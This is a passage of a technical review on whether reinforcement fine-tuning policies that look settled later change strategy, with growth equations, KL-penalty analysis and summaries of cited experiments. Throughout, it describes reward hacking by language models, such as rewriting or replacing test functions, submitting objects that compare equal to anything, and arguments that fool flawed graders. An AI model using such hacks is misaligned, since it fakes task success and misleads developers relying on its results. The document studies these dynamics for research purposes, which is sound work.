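# Strategy drift in extended reinforcement fine-tuning: whether a settled policy later changes

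## Reinforcement fine-tuning and what it means for a policy to settle

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to follow instructions. Developers give the model tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), such a run raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

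Such runs often seem to settle. The reward climbs and levels off, and the outputs at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) resemble the outputs at the next. The question of strategy drift is whether further training will only refine the model's way of doing the task or will change it. This question has to be stated carefully because a flat reward curve can arise in several ways, and because a "step", the usual unit on the horizontal axis, means different things in different runs.

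### One training step

Reinforcement fine-tuning treats a language model as a *policy*, which *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) defines as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. A *rollout* is one sample from that distribution, scored by the reward. A *step* is one update of the weights. In the classic method, REINFORCE, the update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α∇J. This moves the weights θ in the direction that raises the average reward J fastest, scaled by the learning rate α. Training estimates that direction from a sample of rollouts because there are too many possible responses to average over.

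Many of the experiments on drift use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same problem.

In a simple example, a model makes four attempts, or rollouts, at one programming problem. The training program runs each against the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If only the first rollout passes, the group mean is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.75 for the first rollout and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, to get *advantages* of +1.73 and −0.58. The update raises the probability of the words in the first rollout and lowers the probability of the words in the other three. The effect is stronger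 for a rollout the further its advantage is from zero. A clipping rule limits how much changing a probability can improve the training objective in any one round of updates.

If all four attempts pass, the mean reward is 1 and no attempt differs from it, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all four fail. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when the rewards in a group are equal, the reward-driven part of the gradient is exactly zero whatever the weights, and only a KL penalty, if the run has one, still acts. So if three attempts solve the problem and the fourth passes by rewriting the tests, all four score 1, and these rewards neither encourage nor discourage rewriting tests.

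*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero and that the gradient scales with the spread of the rewards. For pass-or-fail scores, *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that the gradient is largest at a success rate of one half, so it shrinks as a policy improves past that rate. If the policy solves a problem 99 percent of the time, about 85 percent of groups of 16 will be all-correct (0.99 to the power 16) and give no gradient. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, reports that the number of all-correct prompts kept rising during training, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a shrinking effective batch. A policy may therefore stop changing late in a run largely because few groups still produce a gradient.

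The policy can still change on a prompt whose group provides no signal. All prompts share one set of weights, so an update from a mixed group elsewhere in the batch can change how the model handles that prompt.

The *proxy reward* is the score on which a model trains, and the *gold reward* is a better measure of the intended goal, which researchers keep out of training and use as a check. *Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward while failing the intended task. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and the complete set as gold. They count an attempt as a hack when it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on gold.

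Most training charts also show a KL penalty and entropy. The *KL penalty* grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before the run. *Entropy* measures how varied the policy's outputs are. When entropy is near zero, the policy almost always produces the same output for a given prompt.

### Why "step 200" has no fixed meaning

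Researchers usually date events in a run by step, but step counts from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers define a step differently. *DeepSeek-R1* defines a step as a single policy update. *DAPO* uses rollout steps, in each of which the model generates 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and is then updated 16 times on those 8,192 responses. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, consider the general case, in which the program generates new responses once every S updates. When S is above 1, the later updates in each cycle use responses from an older version of the policy.

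Even when a step is always one update, the number of rollouts in it varies. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on programming problems for 200 steps, with 256 rollouts in each. The table compares their run with three larger ones. The last column is calculated by multiplication, and in the *DeepSeekMath* row, the batch size of 1,024 is treated as a count of rollouts.

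| Run | Rollouts per update | Groups per update | Learning rate | Rollouts behind 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 1,024 | 16 groups of 64 | 0.000001 | 204,800 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero run) | 512 | 32 groups of 16 | 0.000003 | 102,400 |
| *DAPO* | 512 | 32 groups of 16, on average | 0.000001 | 102,400 |
| Wu and Tang | 256 | 16 groups of 16 | 0.00007 | 51,200 |

If "step 200" of the DAPO run means the two-hundredth rollout step, its entry in the last column becomes 1.6 million. That figure counts only the rollouts used for training. DAPO generates more than that because, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) explains, it discards groups with uniform rewards and keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups to fill the batch. At the low end, Wu and Tang's entire run uses as many rollouts as the first 100 of the R1-Zero run's 10,400 steps.

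The short run did not necessarily move the policy less, since its learning rate is 70 times DAPO's. But learning rates alone don't show how far a policy moved. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses 400 rollouts per step and an even higher learning rate of 0.0001, but it trains LoRA adapters (small added matrices, with the original weights frozen), and a given rate on adapters may not move the policy as far as the same rate on all the weights.

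The number of rollouts matters most when a strategy is rare. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies meaningless answers that a language model acting as judge sometimes accepts as correct. In one of its settings, the policy produces such an answer about 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it about 10 percent of the time, which comes to about one rewarded response per step and implies roughly 250 rollouts per step. With DAPO's 8,192 rollouts between refreshes, the same loophole would be rewarded about 33 times. With 25 rollouts per step, it would be rewarded about once in ten steps, so it would appear late on a chart measured in steps.

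A sound comparison between runs therefore requires the number of updates, rollouts and groups (ideally groups with mixed scores), as well as the learning rate. Some published runs cannot be compared this way. Beigi and colleagues report that sustained hacking began at about step 164 but give no batch size or learning rate, so that step can be compared with other events in their run but with very little else.

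### Strategy, share, settled, drift, shift, collapse

The remaining terms have these meanings:

- A *strategy* is a recognisable way of earning reward, such as solving the problem or exploiting a flaw in the tests.
- The *share* of a strategy is the fraction of rollouts at a given step that use it.
- A policy is *settled* when its shares have stayed within a stated band for a stated number of steps.
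- *Drift* is gradual change in the shares over training.
- A *shift* is a change in which strategy has the largest share, after a settled period.
- *Collapse* is the loss of varied or competent output, as distinct from the adoption of another working strategy.

Each definition leaves a choice to whoever applies it. A strategy's share of the rollouts, for example, depends on how finely one sorts them. The models in Wu and Tang's experiment could overwrite the function that tested their code. Early in training they replaced the tests with assertions that their own solutions then failed, and later with print statements that cannot fail. If both count as "rewrites the tests", one strategy faded and returned, but if each has its own label, one strategy faded and a different one arose. Both descriptions are true of the same rollouts, so researchers have to choose the labels before they can say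 that a strategy shifted.

Sampling noise limits how narrow the band can be. With 256 rollouts and a true share of 50 percent, the measured share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and probably more, because 16 attempts at one problem tend to resemble each other. If the band is plus or minus 2 points, noise will make an unchanged policy appear to move. A band of plus or minus 10 would mask a real change of that size. The mix of problems also differs from batch to batch, and measuring shares on a fixed set of prompts removes this variation.

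The required number of steps matters just as much. Wu and Tang's models made mostly honest attempts from about step 10 to about step 25. A rule that requires ten quiet steps might count this period as settled, but a rule that requires fifty cannot. Neither rule is wrong, because calling a policy settled describes its past behavior without predicting whether it will change.

The *onset* of a new behaviour is the first step at which its share of rollouts passes a stated threshold and stays above it. Beigi and colleagues use a more lenient definition, the first checkpoint at which the hack rate is at least 25 percent for two evaluations in a row. Onset can come well before a shift, since at 25 percent another strategy may still account for three quarters of the rollouts.

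Collapse needs its own term because it can look like a shift if one tracks only the decline of the old strategy. *hacktrace* (2026), on reward hacking in code generation, distinguishes the two in a table of end states. In one set of ten runs with different random seeds, seven ended as "hacking": they passed between 90 and 100 percent of the visible tests and under 2 percent of the full tests. Two ended as "collapsed" and passed no tests of either kind. All nine ended with little or no honest success, but only the seven had switched to a strategy that earned reward. The tenth run is labelled "alive and honest", though it passed 8 percent of the visible tests and none of the full ones, so the distinction between honest failure and collapse is evidently also a matter of judgement.

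### Three reasons why a share may be flat

If the shares have stayed in their bands for a few hundred steps, we cannot tell why from the chart alone, and the possible reasons have very different implications for the next few hundred steps.

The policy may be at an *attractor*, a stable fixed point to which it returns after a disturbance. If chance raises a rival strategy from 2 percent of rollouts to 10, further training brings it back to 2, typically because the rival earns less reward. People tend to mean this when they say that a policy has converged. However, a policy that recovers from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one. The reward can also only correct for strategies that appear in the rollouts, so a policy may look stable against every rival it has sampled and still be displaced by one it has not.

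The policy may also be on a *plateau* that it is slowly leaving. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes a theoretical analysis by Yao and colleagues in which training has two stages. At first the policy mostly samples options that it already favours and that earn a good reward. Their probabilities rise quickly, while the probability of the best option stays flat. The policy samples the best option often enough for its probability to climb only after long exploration, once the good options have saturated. Towards the end of the first stage, the policy would look settled to anyone who inspected the shares. Movement can also be too small to see. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100 percent, a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent does not show, even if the strategy's share is doubling at regular intervals.

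The remaining possibility is a *tie*, in which two strategies earn the same average reward, so nothing corrects a change in their shares. Ties are not unusual. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy reward as a compression of what people want, one that maps many different behaviours to the same score. Its example is a flawed evaluator that gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. The update treats the two the same, although the difference matters greatly to the developer.

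The shares of two strategies can also change when both earn the same average reward. If both always succeed, every attempt in a group gets the same reward, so the reward produces no update. If each succeeds 60 percent of the time, many groups contain both successes and failures, and each update favours whichever strategy happened to do better in that batch. These updates cancel on average, but the shares can still wander a long way because the reward does nothing to restore them. A KL penalty limits this by pulling the shares towards those of the reference model, even when the rewards are equal.

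To distinguish these cases experimentally, one could copy a checkpoint, disturb it by training briefly on examples of the rival strategy, and then resume the original training. At an attractor, the rival's share falls back. In a tie, it stays near its new value or drifts from there. On a plateau, if the rival is the better strategy, the disturbance makes the takeover happen sooner. A gentler test is to continue the same checkpoint several times with different random seeds. Runs leaving a plateau should move in the same direction, while runs in a tie should spread out. Beigi and colleagues did continue a single checkpoint, from near step 180, along several branches, but they varied the reward and did not disturb the policy, so their experiment does not distinguish these cases.

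### Hard cases for the definitions

A model's method can change while its reward stays flat. Beigi and colleagues show a list-sorting problem at successive checkpoints. At step 20 the model sorts the list, but at step 40 it submits an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so a comparison with the right answer succeeds. Both submissions pass the proxy tests, so the reward on this problem doesn't change. The definitions above are based on each strategy's share, so if the second method overtakes the first after a settled period, there has been a shift even if the reward is flat. Reward can also rise for a thousand steps without drift in this sense, if the model is only getting better at one strategy.

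A policy can look settled on average while its strategies shift in opposite directions on different kinds of problem. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of what post-training changes in reasoning, finds that reinforcement learning does not always converge on a single strategy and can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems. For example, a batch might be half geometry and half counting problems, and the model might either write equations or enumerate cases. At first it writes equations on 70 percent of the geometry problems and 30 percent of the counting problems, and later these figures are reversed. The average share of equations is 50 percent at both times, and it stays at 50 percent throughout if the two shifts happen at the same rate. The policy is then settled on average, even though the leading strategy has changed within each kind of problem. The definitions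 cover this case only if a claim that a policy has settled specifies which prompts it applies to. Evidence that a policy is settled on average over the training prompts does not show that it is settled on each kind of prompt.

Some strategies appear only after someone changes the training conditions. In the R1-Zero run, the developers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and accuracy and response length both jumped. The second training stage of DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used a reward from a model of human preferences only in the last 400, because they had found that more steps with this signal may lead to reward hacking. A new strategy that took over at either point would meet the definition of a shift, but it would be poor evidence that a settled policy can leave its strategy on its own, because the objective or the constraints had changed. Shifts under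 constant conditions should therefore be counted separately from shifts under changed conditions.

Constant training conditions are less common than one might expect. The R1-Zero training program replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over the run. These replacements were scheduled in advance, but each one changed the objective. Under a strict definition, no stretch of the run longer than 400 steps had constant conditions. It seems more sensible to count such a run as constant and report the scheduled changes.

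### Forgetting, and change within a conversation

Strategy drift is a change in how a policy earns reward on the tasks it is training on, while *forgetting* is the loss of skills it had before the run, usually on other tasks. A model can forget without drifting. For example, it may keep one strategy on programming problems for thousands of steps while its translation gets worse. But the two are probably not independent. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from his course on post-training, reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the KL divergence between the original and trained policies, measured on the new task's data, accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting. KL divergence reflects every change in the distribution, including changes of wording that leave the strategy as it was, so it cannot replace measuring the share of each strategy.

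People also use "drift" for a change in a model's manner over one long conversation. The weights stay the same throughout, and the change comes from the growing context. Starting a new conversation restores the original behaviour, but it does not undo a shift from training, because training changes the weights.

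## How a rare strategy can grow unseen and then take over

A policy that looks settled may already occasionally use the strategy that will later dominate. If that strategy accounts for 1 percent of rollouts and earns slightly more reward, training tends to increase its share from the first step, but so slowly that hundreds of steps can pass before a chart shows any change. A very simple model of policy gradient training shows why this delay occurs and how long it lasts.

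### The growth equation

Suppose a policy has only two strategies, honest solving and hacking, with one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Let p be the probability of hacking, D the reward gap (the average reward of hacking minus that of honest solving) and n the learning rate.

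Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give the update for this setting in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Each step changes a strategy's logit by the product of n, the strategy's share, and its reward minus the policy's average reward.

The average reward is the honest reward plus pD. Hacking beats that average by (1−p)D, so its logit rises by nDp(1−p). Honest solving falls short by pD, so its logit falls by the same amount. The gap between the two logits equals the log-odds of hacking, ln(p/(1−p)), which therefore rises by 2nDp(1−p) per step. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which gives

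dp/dt = 2nD p²(1−p)²

with t measured in steps.

When p is small, this is close to 2nDp², so doubling the share quadruples the speed of growth. The share is squared because a rare strategy seldom appears in the rollouts, which makes its logit move slowly, and because even a sizeable change in the logit adds little to a probability near zero.

Suppose honest solving earns an average reward of 0.8 and hacking earns 1.0, a gap D of 0.2. The learning rate n is 0.5, and hacking's share of rollouts, p, starts at 1 percent. This learning rate applies to logits and is not comparable with the far smaller rates that developers use on network weights. Integrating the equation over t steps gives 2nDt = F(p) − F(0.01), where F(p) = 2 ln(p/(1−p)) + 1/(1−p) − 1/p. Hacking then makes up about 1.6 percent of rollouts at step 200, 4.3 percent at step 400 and 16 percent at step 500, and it reaches half near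 step 541.

The reward curve gives little warning, because the average reward rises only from 0.802 to 0.809 over the first 400 steps. A model taken from the run at step 400 would still be honest in more than 95 percent of its attempts. The rare strategy's share of attempts takes 1,082 steps to grow from 1 to 99 percent, but only about 133 of those to go from 10 to 90 percent. The training conditions stay the same throughout.

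The time hacking takes to reach a half share depends strongly on its starting share. Starting at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it needs about 5,060 steps, roughly nine times as many. Halving the reward gap doubles the time, so the takeover also comes later if the model keeps improving at honest solving, which narrows the gap. GRPO shortens the time because it divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of 80 percent on every problem, that deviation is 0.4, so early growth is about 2.5 times as fast, and hacking that starts at 1 percent reaches half in a little over 200 steps.

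### Logistic growth

A different assumption about the update gives the logistic equation, which also describes a population filling a limited space:

dp/dt = nD p(1−p)

Here the log-odds rise by the same amount, nD, at every step. The table compares the two laws for a share that starts at 1 percent. The logistic curve has a slower rate, chosen so that both curves reach 50 percent at step 541.

| Step | Softmax policy gradient | Logistic growth |
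|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 2.4% | 11% |
| 400 | 4.3% | 23% |
| 500 | 16% | 41% |
| 541 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 | 89% | 62% |

Logistic growth is much easier to forecast because the log-odds rise in a straight line, which can be extended from early measurements to predict when the strategy will reach 50 percent. Under softmax policy gradient, the log-odds rise by about 0.002 per step at the start, and extending that slope predicts 50 percent near step 2,320, more than four times the actual number of steps. The starting share also matters much less under logistic growth. A strategy that starts at 0.1 percent takes only about one and a half times as long as one that starts at 1 percent.

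The algorithm determines which law applies. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, derives both laws for idealised versions of GRPO. Its equation for plain GRPO reduces to the squared law when there are two strategies. The logistic law appears when a KL term keeps each new policy close to the previous one, rather than to a fixed reference model. Logistic growth also follows from natural gradient ascent, which rescales each update to correct for how softmax distorts distances between probabilities.

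Both laws simplify how a large network behaves. A language model's strategies are patterns spread over thousands of words, so no single logit corresponds to hacking. The strategies also share weights, so an update that strengthens one can strengthen or weaken another. Finally, the reward gap changes as the model gets better at its task.

Some evidence suggests that the simplification is tolerable. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for the shares of strategies under GRPO, DAPO and the related algorithm GSPO. In these equations, probability moves faster between strategies than among the responses within one strategy, so treating a whole strategy as a unit is a fair approximation. *Ray Interference* (2019), a study of plateaus in reinforcement learning, found that replacing a simple policy with deeper or wider neural networks did not change the dynamics qualitatively.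 However, it used small networks and artificial choice problems, a setting very different from language model training.

The growth equation implies that doubling the learning rate halves the wait before a takeover. But *Small steps no more* (2025), which studies the same update with sampled rewards, found that higher learning rates can produce longer plateaus, and leaves the reason open. One large update can push the policy so far towards a mediocre option that it almost stops sampling anything else. The equation is therefore better evidence for the shape of a takeover (long and flat, then steep) than for its timing.

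### When most attempts fail

Early in a real run, many attempts earn nothing, so honest solving and hacking compete with failure as well as with each other. With this third option, the share of the best strategy can fall at first.

Mei and colleagues give an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compare two starting policies that both choose the worst option 94 percent of the time. If the best option starts at 5 percent and the second-best at 1 percent, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two figures swapped, the policy moves to the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Both good options earn far more than the initial average reward, and the more common one receives larger updates. As it grows, it takes probability from every other option, including the best one. Mei and colleagues prove that the best option's probability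 is sure to keep rising only once its ratio to the worst option's probability passes a threshold, which is 4 in this example.

In 2026, the research group Geodesic simulated a version of this contest using a softmax policy over three actions, which stand for honest solving, hacking and failing. Honest solving works on 80 percent of tasks and hacking always works, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1.0. The policy starts with a low success rate, and the researchers varied how the probability not assigned to failing was split between honest solving and hacking.

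They first computed the exact average update at each step. When honest solving and hacking started out equally likely, the policy learned to hack. When hacking started out much rarer, the policy learned honest solving first. But among policies that rarely fail, the updates always moved the policy towards hacking, so enough further training would complete the switch to hacking.

The second set of simulations drew a small number of attempts at each step, as real training does. Geodesic used an update equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Runs from the same starting policy ended with different policies, depending on what they happened to sample in the first few steps. Some starting policies that stayed honest for all the steps simulated under the exact update had a real chance of turning to hacking under the sampled one.

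The paper also suggests an experiment with its interactive model. A run that starts out favouring honest solving will probably end with the honest strategy, but if one allows more update steps and changes nothing else, the trajectories turn sharply towards hacking. According to the growth equation, once failures have almost disappeared, only honest solving and hacking are left, and the time before hacking takes over depends on how much of it survived the first phase. The shorter run ended with honest solving only because it stopped earlier in the same process. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge from the end of a run whether a strategy is safe.

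Geodesic caution that these toy models do not prove that language models behave the same way. They also did not test several extensions, including training on many tasks at once and policies with far more than three actions.

### Which strategy wins in the limit

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove what happens if this kind of training continues forever. They consider a policy that mixes any number of fixed component policies, with softmax weights that follow the exact gradient of the average reward. As long as the rewards are not all equal:

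- The weight of every component that earns less than the maximum reward tends to zero.
- If two components both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps increasing.

The proof of the second part uses the exponential of minus each component's logit, which is small when the component is common. For two components with equal reward, the difference between these quantities stays fixed at some value c. If v is the leader's quantity, the ratio of the leader's weight to the other's is 1 + c/v. Both components earn more than the average as long as anything worse remains, so v keeps falling and the ratio keeps growing.

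For example, suppose two strategies that always succeed start at 2 percent and 1 percent of attempts, and the other 97 percent fail. When failures have fallen to half of attempts, the first strategy has about 43 percent and the second about 7 percent. When failures have fallen to 4 percent, the first has about 92 percent and the second less than 4 percent. The ratio between them has grown from two to one to about 25 to one, although both always earned the same reward. Under natural gradient ascent, as Barzdukas and colleagues note, the ratio would have stayed at two to one. Equal rewards keep the strategies' shares fixed only after the policy has dropped everything worse, and by then one of the tied strategies may have almost vanished.

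Under the proposition, an early lead decides which of two equally good strategies wins, but a worse strategy's lead only delays the better one's takeover. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* places more weight on the lead. It finds that training with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO amplifies the model's existing preferences until one strategy dominates. That is compatible with the proposition if "in the limit" means longer than anyone trains. The example from Mei and colleagues took 7,000 updates with a gap of only 0.1 between the two best options, and it would take longer with a smaller gap or a rarer best option.

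The proposition also assumes that the components never change and no strategy ever has zero weight. The experiments tested the idea on small language models deliberately built as mixtures, and reinforcement learning did select the component with the higher reward. Models not built this way may not contain such clearly separated components.

### A strategy has to succeed before it can grow

In the equations so far, a strategy with a share of one in a million still gets a tiny push at every step. In real training, it gets none until it appears in a rollout, and even then a group of attempts gives no signal if they all score the same. A rare strategy's early growth is therefore a matter of chance.

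Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this stage in a text game simple enough for them to compute the right decision exactly. The player must get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, using one of two tools, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. Occasionally the rule has changed and only the hammer works. Every failure produces the same message, so after one failure the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule. If rules change 5 percent of the time, the probability of a change is 21 percent after the key fails once and 57 percent after it fails twice. The best plan is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

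The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player. They controlled how often the models saw the switch at the right moment, from once in 23 decisions down to once in 23,000, by making that player switch too late in most games. They then trained the models with GRPO for 200 steps of 512 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time. A run "took off" if the model learned to switch on more than half of nine test rules.

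Out of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, the model learned to switch to the hammer for none of the nine rules in 138, for all nine in 53, and for some of them in only 19. The same starting model could learn to switch in one run and not in another. In one successful run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points, evidently because it had learned the general habit of switching from the other rules.

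To predict which runs would take off, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues computed a single number before training began. For each problem, the untrained model gives the chance q that one attempt switches at the right moment and wins. A group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1−q)^N. Adding these probabilities over every group in the planned run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, this count predicted the outcome well:

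| Expected successful groups | Share of runs that take off |
|---|---|
| About 10 | 1 in 10 |
| About 35 | 1 in 2 |
| About 80 | 9 in 10 |

Counting attempts worked less well. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs took off when the groups held 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten when they held 256. A second success in a group adds little, since the first already points the update towards the new action. Counting distinct problems also failed, because showing the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once raised successful runs from one in ten to all ten.

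The result most relevant to extended training is that most runs learned a rare switch when given more attempts. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it. The researchers then repeated the one-in-232 case with four and eight times as many attempts, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the predicted 15.1. Someone who saw only the shorter runs could have concluded that reinforcement learning was unable to find the switch.

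The effect of rarity on the amount of training needed is closer to the squared growth law than to the logistic one. Based on the count, a one-in-232 switch needs about four times the original budget to reach even odds. A switch ten times rarer needs about 40 times the original budget, though this figure is an extrapolation that the researchers did not test. A tenfold drop in the starting share therefore requires about ten times as much training. For a drop from 1 to 0.1 percent, the squared law gives a factor of about nine, and the logistic law gives a factor of one and a half.

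### How long discovery might take

Suppose a hack works on any problem, but the model finds it in only one attempt in 10,000, and each step uses 16 groups of 16 attempts. Each group then has a 0.0016 probability of containing a success, so a successful group appears about once every 39 steps on average. If the chance of success stays constant, the expected number of successful groups is about 5 by step 200 and reaches 35 near step 1,370. In a run the size of DAPO's, with 512 groups of 16 in each round of rollouts, it would reach 35 in about 43 rounds.

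The example assumes that the other attempts in each group fail. If honest attempts instead always solve four fifths of the problems and never solve the rest, a hack scores higher than honest attempts only on the problems they fail. The expected count then reaches 35 near step 6,840.

The chance of success is also unlikely to stay constant. In the runs where the switch was too rare to learn, training cut the small probability that the original model gave it by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so training kept rewarding the key, and the hammer became less likely even though it had not failed. If a hack's chance halved in the same way early in a run, the wait in the first example would grow from 1,370 steps to about 2,700. A policy can move away from a strategy that would earn more reward because it has not yet sampled enough successes.

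Practice, by contrast, makes a winning switch more likely. In runs with repeated problems, 100 steps of training multiplied the chance of such a switch by about six on problems the model had seen eight times, and by about 2.5 on problems it had not seen. According to the paper, the count in such runs is a lower bound.

Models that failed to take off in one run could still do so with more training. When the researchers continued training such models, 21 of 30 runs learned the switch, compared with nine of ten from the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine of ten models took off in one long run, but when the same budget was divided into eight shorter runs, each restarting from the original model, only three of ten took off in any of them. Progress towards a takeover can therefore accumulate in the weights with little change in measured behaviour. This is a reason to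 keep training when the strategy is a useful skill, but also to worry about long runs in particular when it is a hack.

The numbers may differ for large models. In 910 runs under thirteen training recipes, including one with a KL penalty, successful groups remained the best thing to count, but some recipes needed up to three times as many. The largest model trained had 85 million parameters. The researchers also examined OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for them to train it. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game, but the reason for a threshold probably generalises: an outcome-based reward cannot strengthen a strategy that has not yet won, or whose wins appear too rarely in the run.

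### Strategies that the model has yet to build

The growth equations and the count of successful groups both start from a strategy the model can already carry out, if rarely. Other strategies may require the network to develop an ability it lacks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when training moves from a simple policy to a more complex one.

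Their theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its confidence over all possible settings of a network's weights rather than holding one policy, and shifts that confidence as data arrive. Where the confidence moves depends on two quantities. *Regret* is how far a policy's average reward falls below the best achievable. The *local learning coefficient* measures complexity by the geometry of the weights, and is lower when a larger region of nearby settings performs almost equally well.

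With N sampled attempts, the learner prefers the region with the lowest value of N × regret + coefficient × log N. The term for regret grows in proportion to N, while the term for complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore win while data are scarce, and a complex policy with lower regret must win eventually. The preference changes at a critical N, which satisfies

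N / log N = (difference in coefficients) / (difference in regret)

If the coefficients differ by 100 and the regrets by 0.1, the critical number is about 9,100 attempts. If the regrets differ by 0.05, it is about 19,800. The change from one region to the other can be abrupt because the learner's confidence depends exponentially on the quantity being compared.

The experiments used a grid of 11 by 11 open cells in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. The researchers trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each of twelve combinations of settings. At intermediate settings, training typically passed through these stages, with long plateaus and fast transitions between them:

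- The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is and wherever the cheese is.
- It heads for the top-left corner, and takes a route through the cheese if one lies on the way.
- It goes directly to the cheese.

Elliott and colleagues estimated the local learning coefficient in 25 runs at one combination of settings. The average was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Regret dropped and complexity rose at each transition, as the theory predicts. At some settings, however, the runs skipped the corner-seeking stage and moved straight from the first policy to the last.

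The plateaus are weak evidence for this theory in particular, because the growth equation also produces a long flat stretch followed by a rapid change. The rise in complexity is stronger evidence, because the growth equation does not require the winning strategy to be more complex. But the formula describes the Bayesian learner, and the authors say its exact relation to gradient-based training is still an open problem. Their main theorem also requires a condition that holds when actions have certain outcomes but can fail when the outcomes are random. So the formula does not predict the step at which a language model will change its strategy.

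Elliott and colleagues conclude more broadly from the experiments that a later policy can differ in kind from earlier ones and can involve a fundamental change in the underlying algorithm. They contrast this with what they call the standard view, in which later policies refine earlier ones and add to them. On their account, a policy may stay on a plateau because a simpler solution is screening off a better one, and further training may replace the simpler solution altogether.

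The gridworld partly supports that claim. When the cheese is above and to the left of the mouse, the corner-seeking policy and the final policy both reach it by a shortest path, so the change of strategy isn't visible on those layouts. But the corner-seeking policy walks away from the cheese when it is below or to the right, and refining that behavior would not take the mouse to it.

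## What holds a policy in place: the KL penalty, entropy loss and lock-in

In the growth equations, a strategy that earns more reward eventually takes over, however rare it is at the start. Yet many policies stay the same for thousands of steps. A KL penalty can make a policy settle before the better strategy takes over. Falling entropy can also stop a policy from changing, whatever strategy it uses, because training relies on differences between attempts and tends to remove them.

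### The optimum under a KL penalty

A run with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus b times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, where b is the penalty's weight. Exactly one policy achieves the maximum, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives its formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For as long as the reference model stays the same, a response that is rare under it needs a higher reward to become common.

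Suppose every honest attempt scores 0.8, every hack scores 1.0, and the reference model hacks once in 10,000 attempts. The formula multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(0.2/b). With b = 0.05, that factor is about 55, and the final policy hacks in about 0.5 percent of rollouts. With b = 0.02, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy hacks in about 69 percent.

At the higher weight, the policy has a true attractor, because above 0.5 percent the penalty for leaving the reference outweighs the extra reward from hacking. The optimum depends only on the rewards and the reference, not on the policy's route to it or the number of further steps. A developer who keeps the rewards and the reference constant can reasonably argue that hacking will not take over, even after a million more steps.

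However, the argument depends heavily on b. Hacking reaches half of all rollouts when the reward gap is 9.2 times b, where 9.2 is the natural logarithm of the reference model's odds against hacking. The required gap is 0.46 at b = 0.05, but only 0.18 at b = 0.02.

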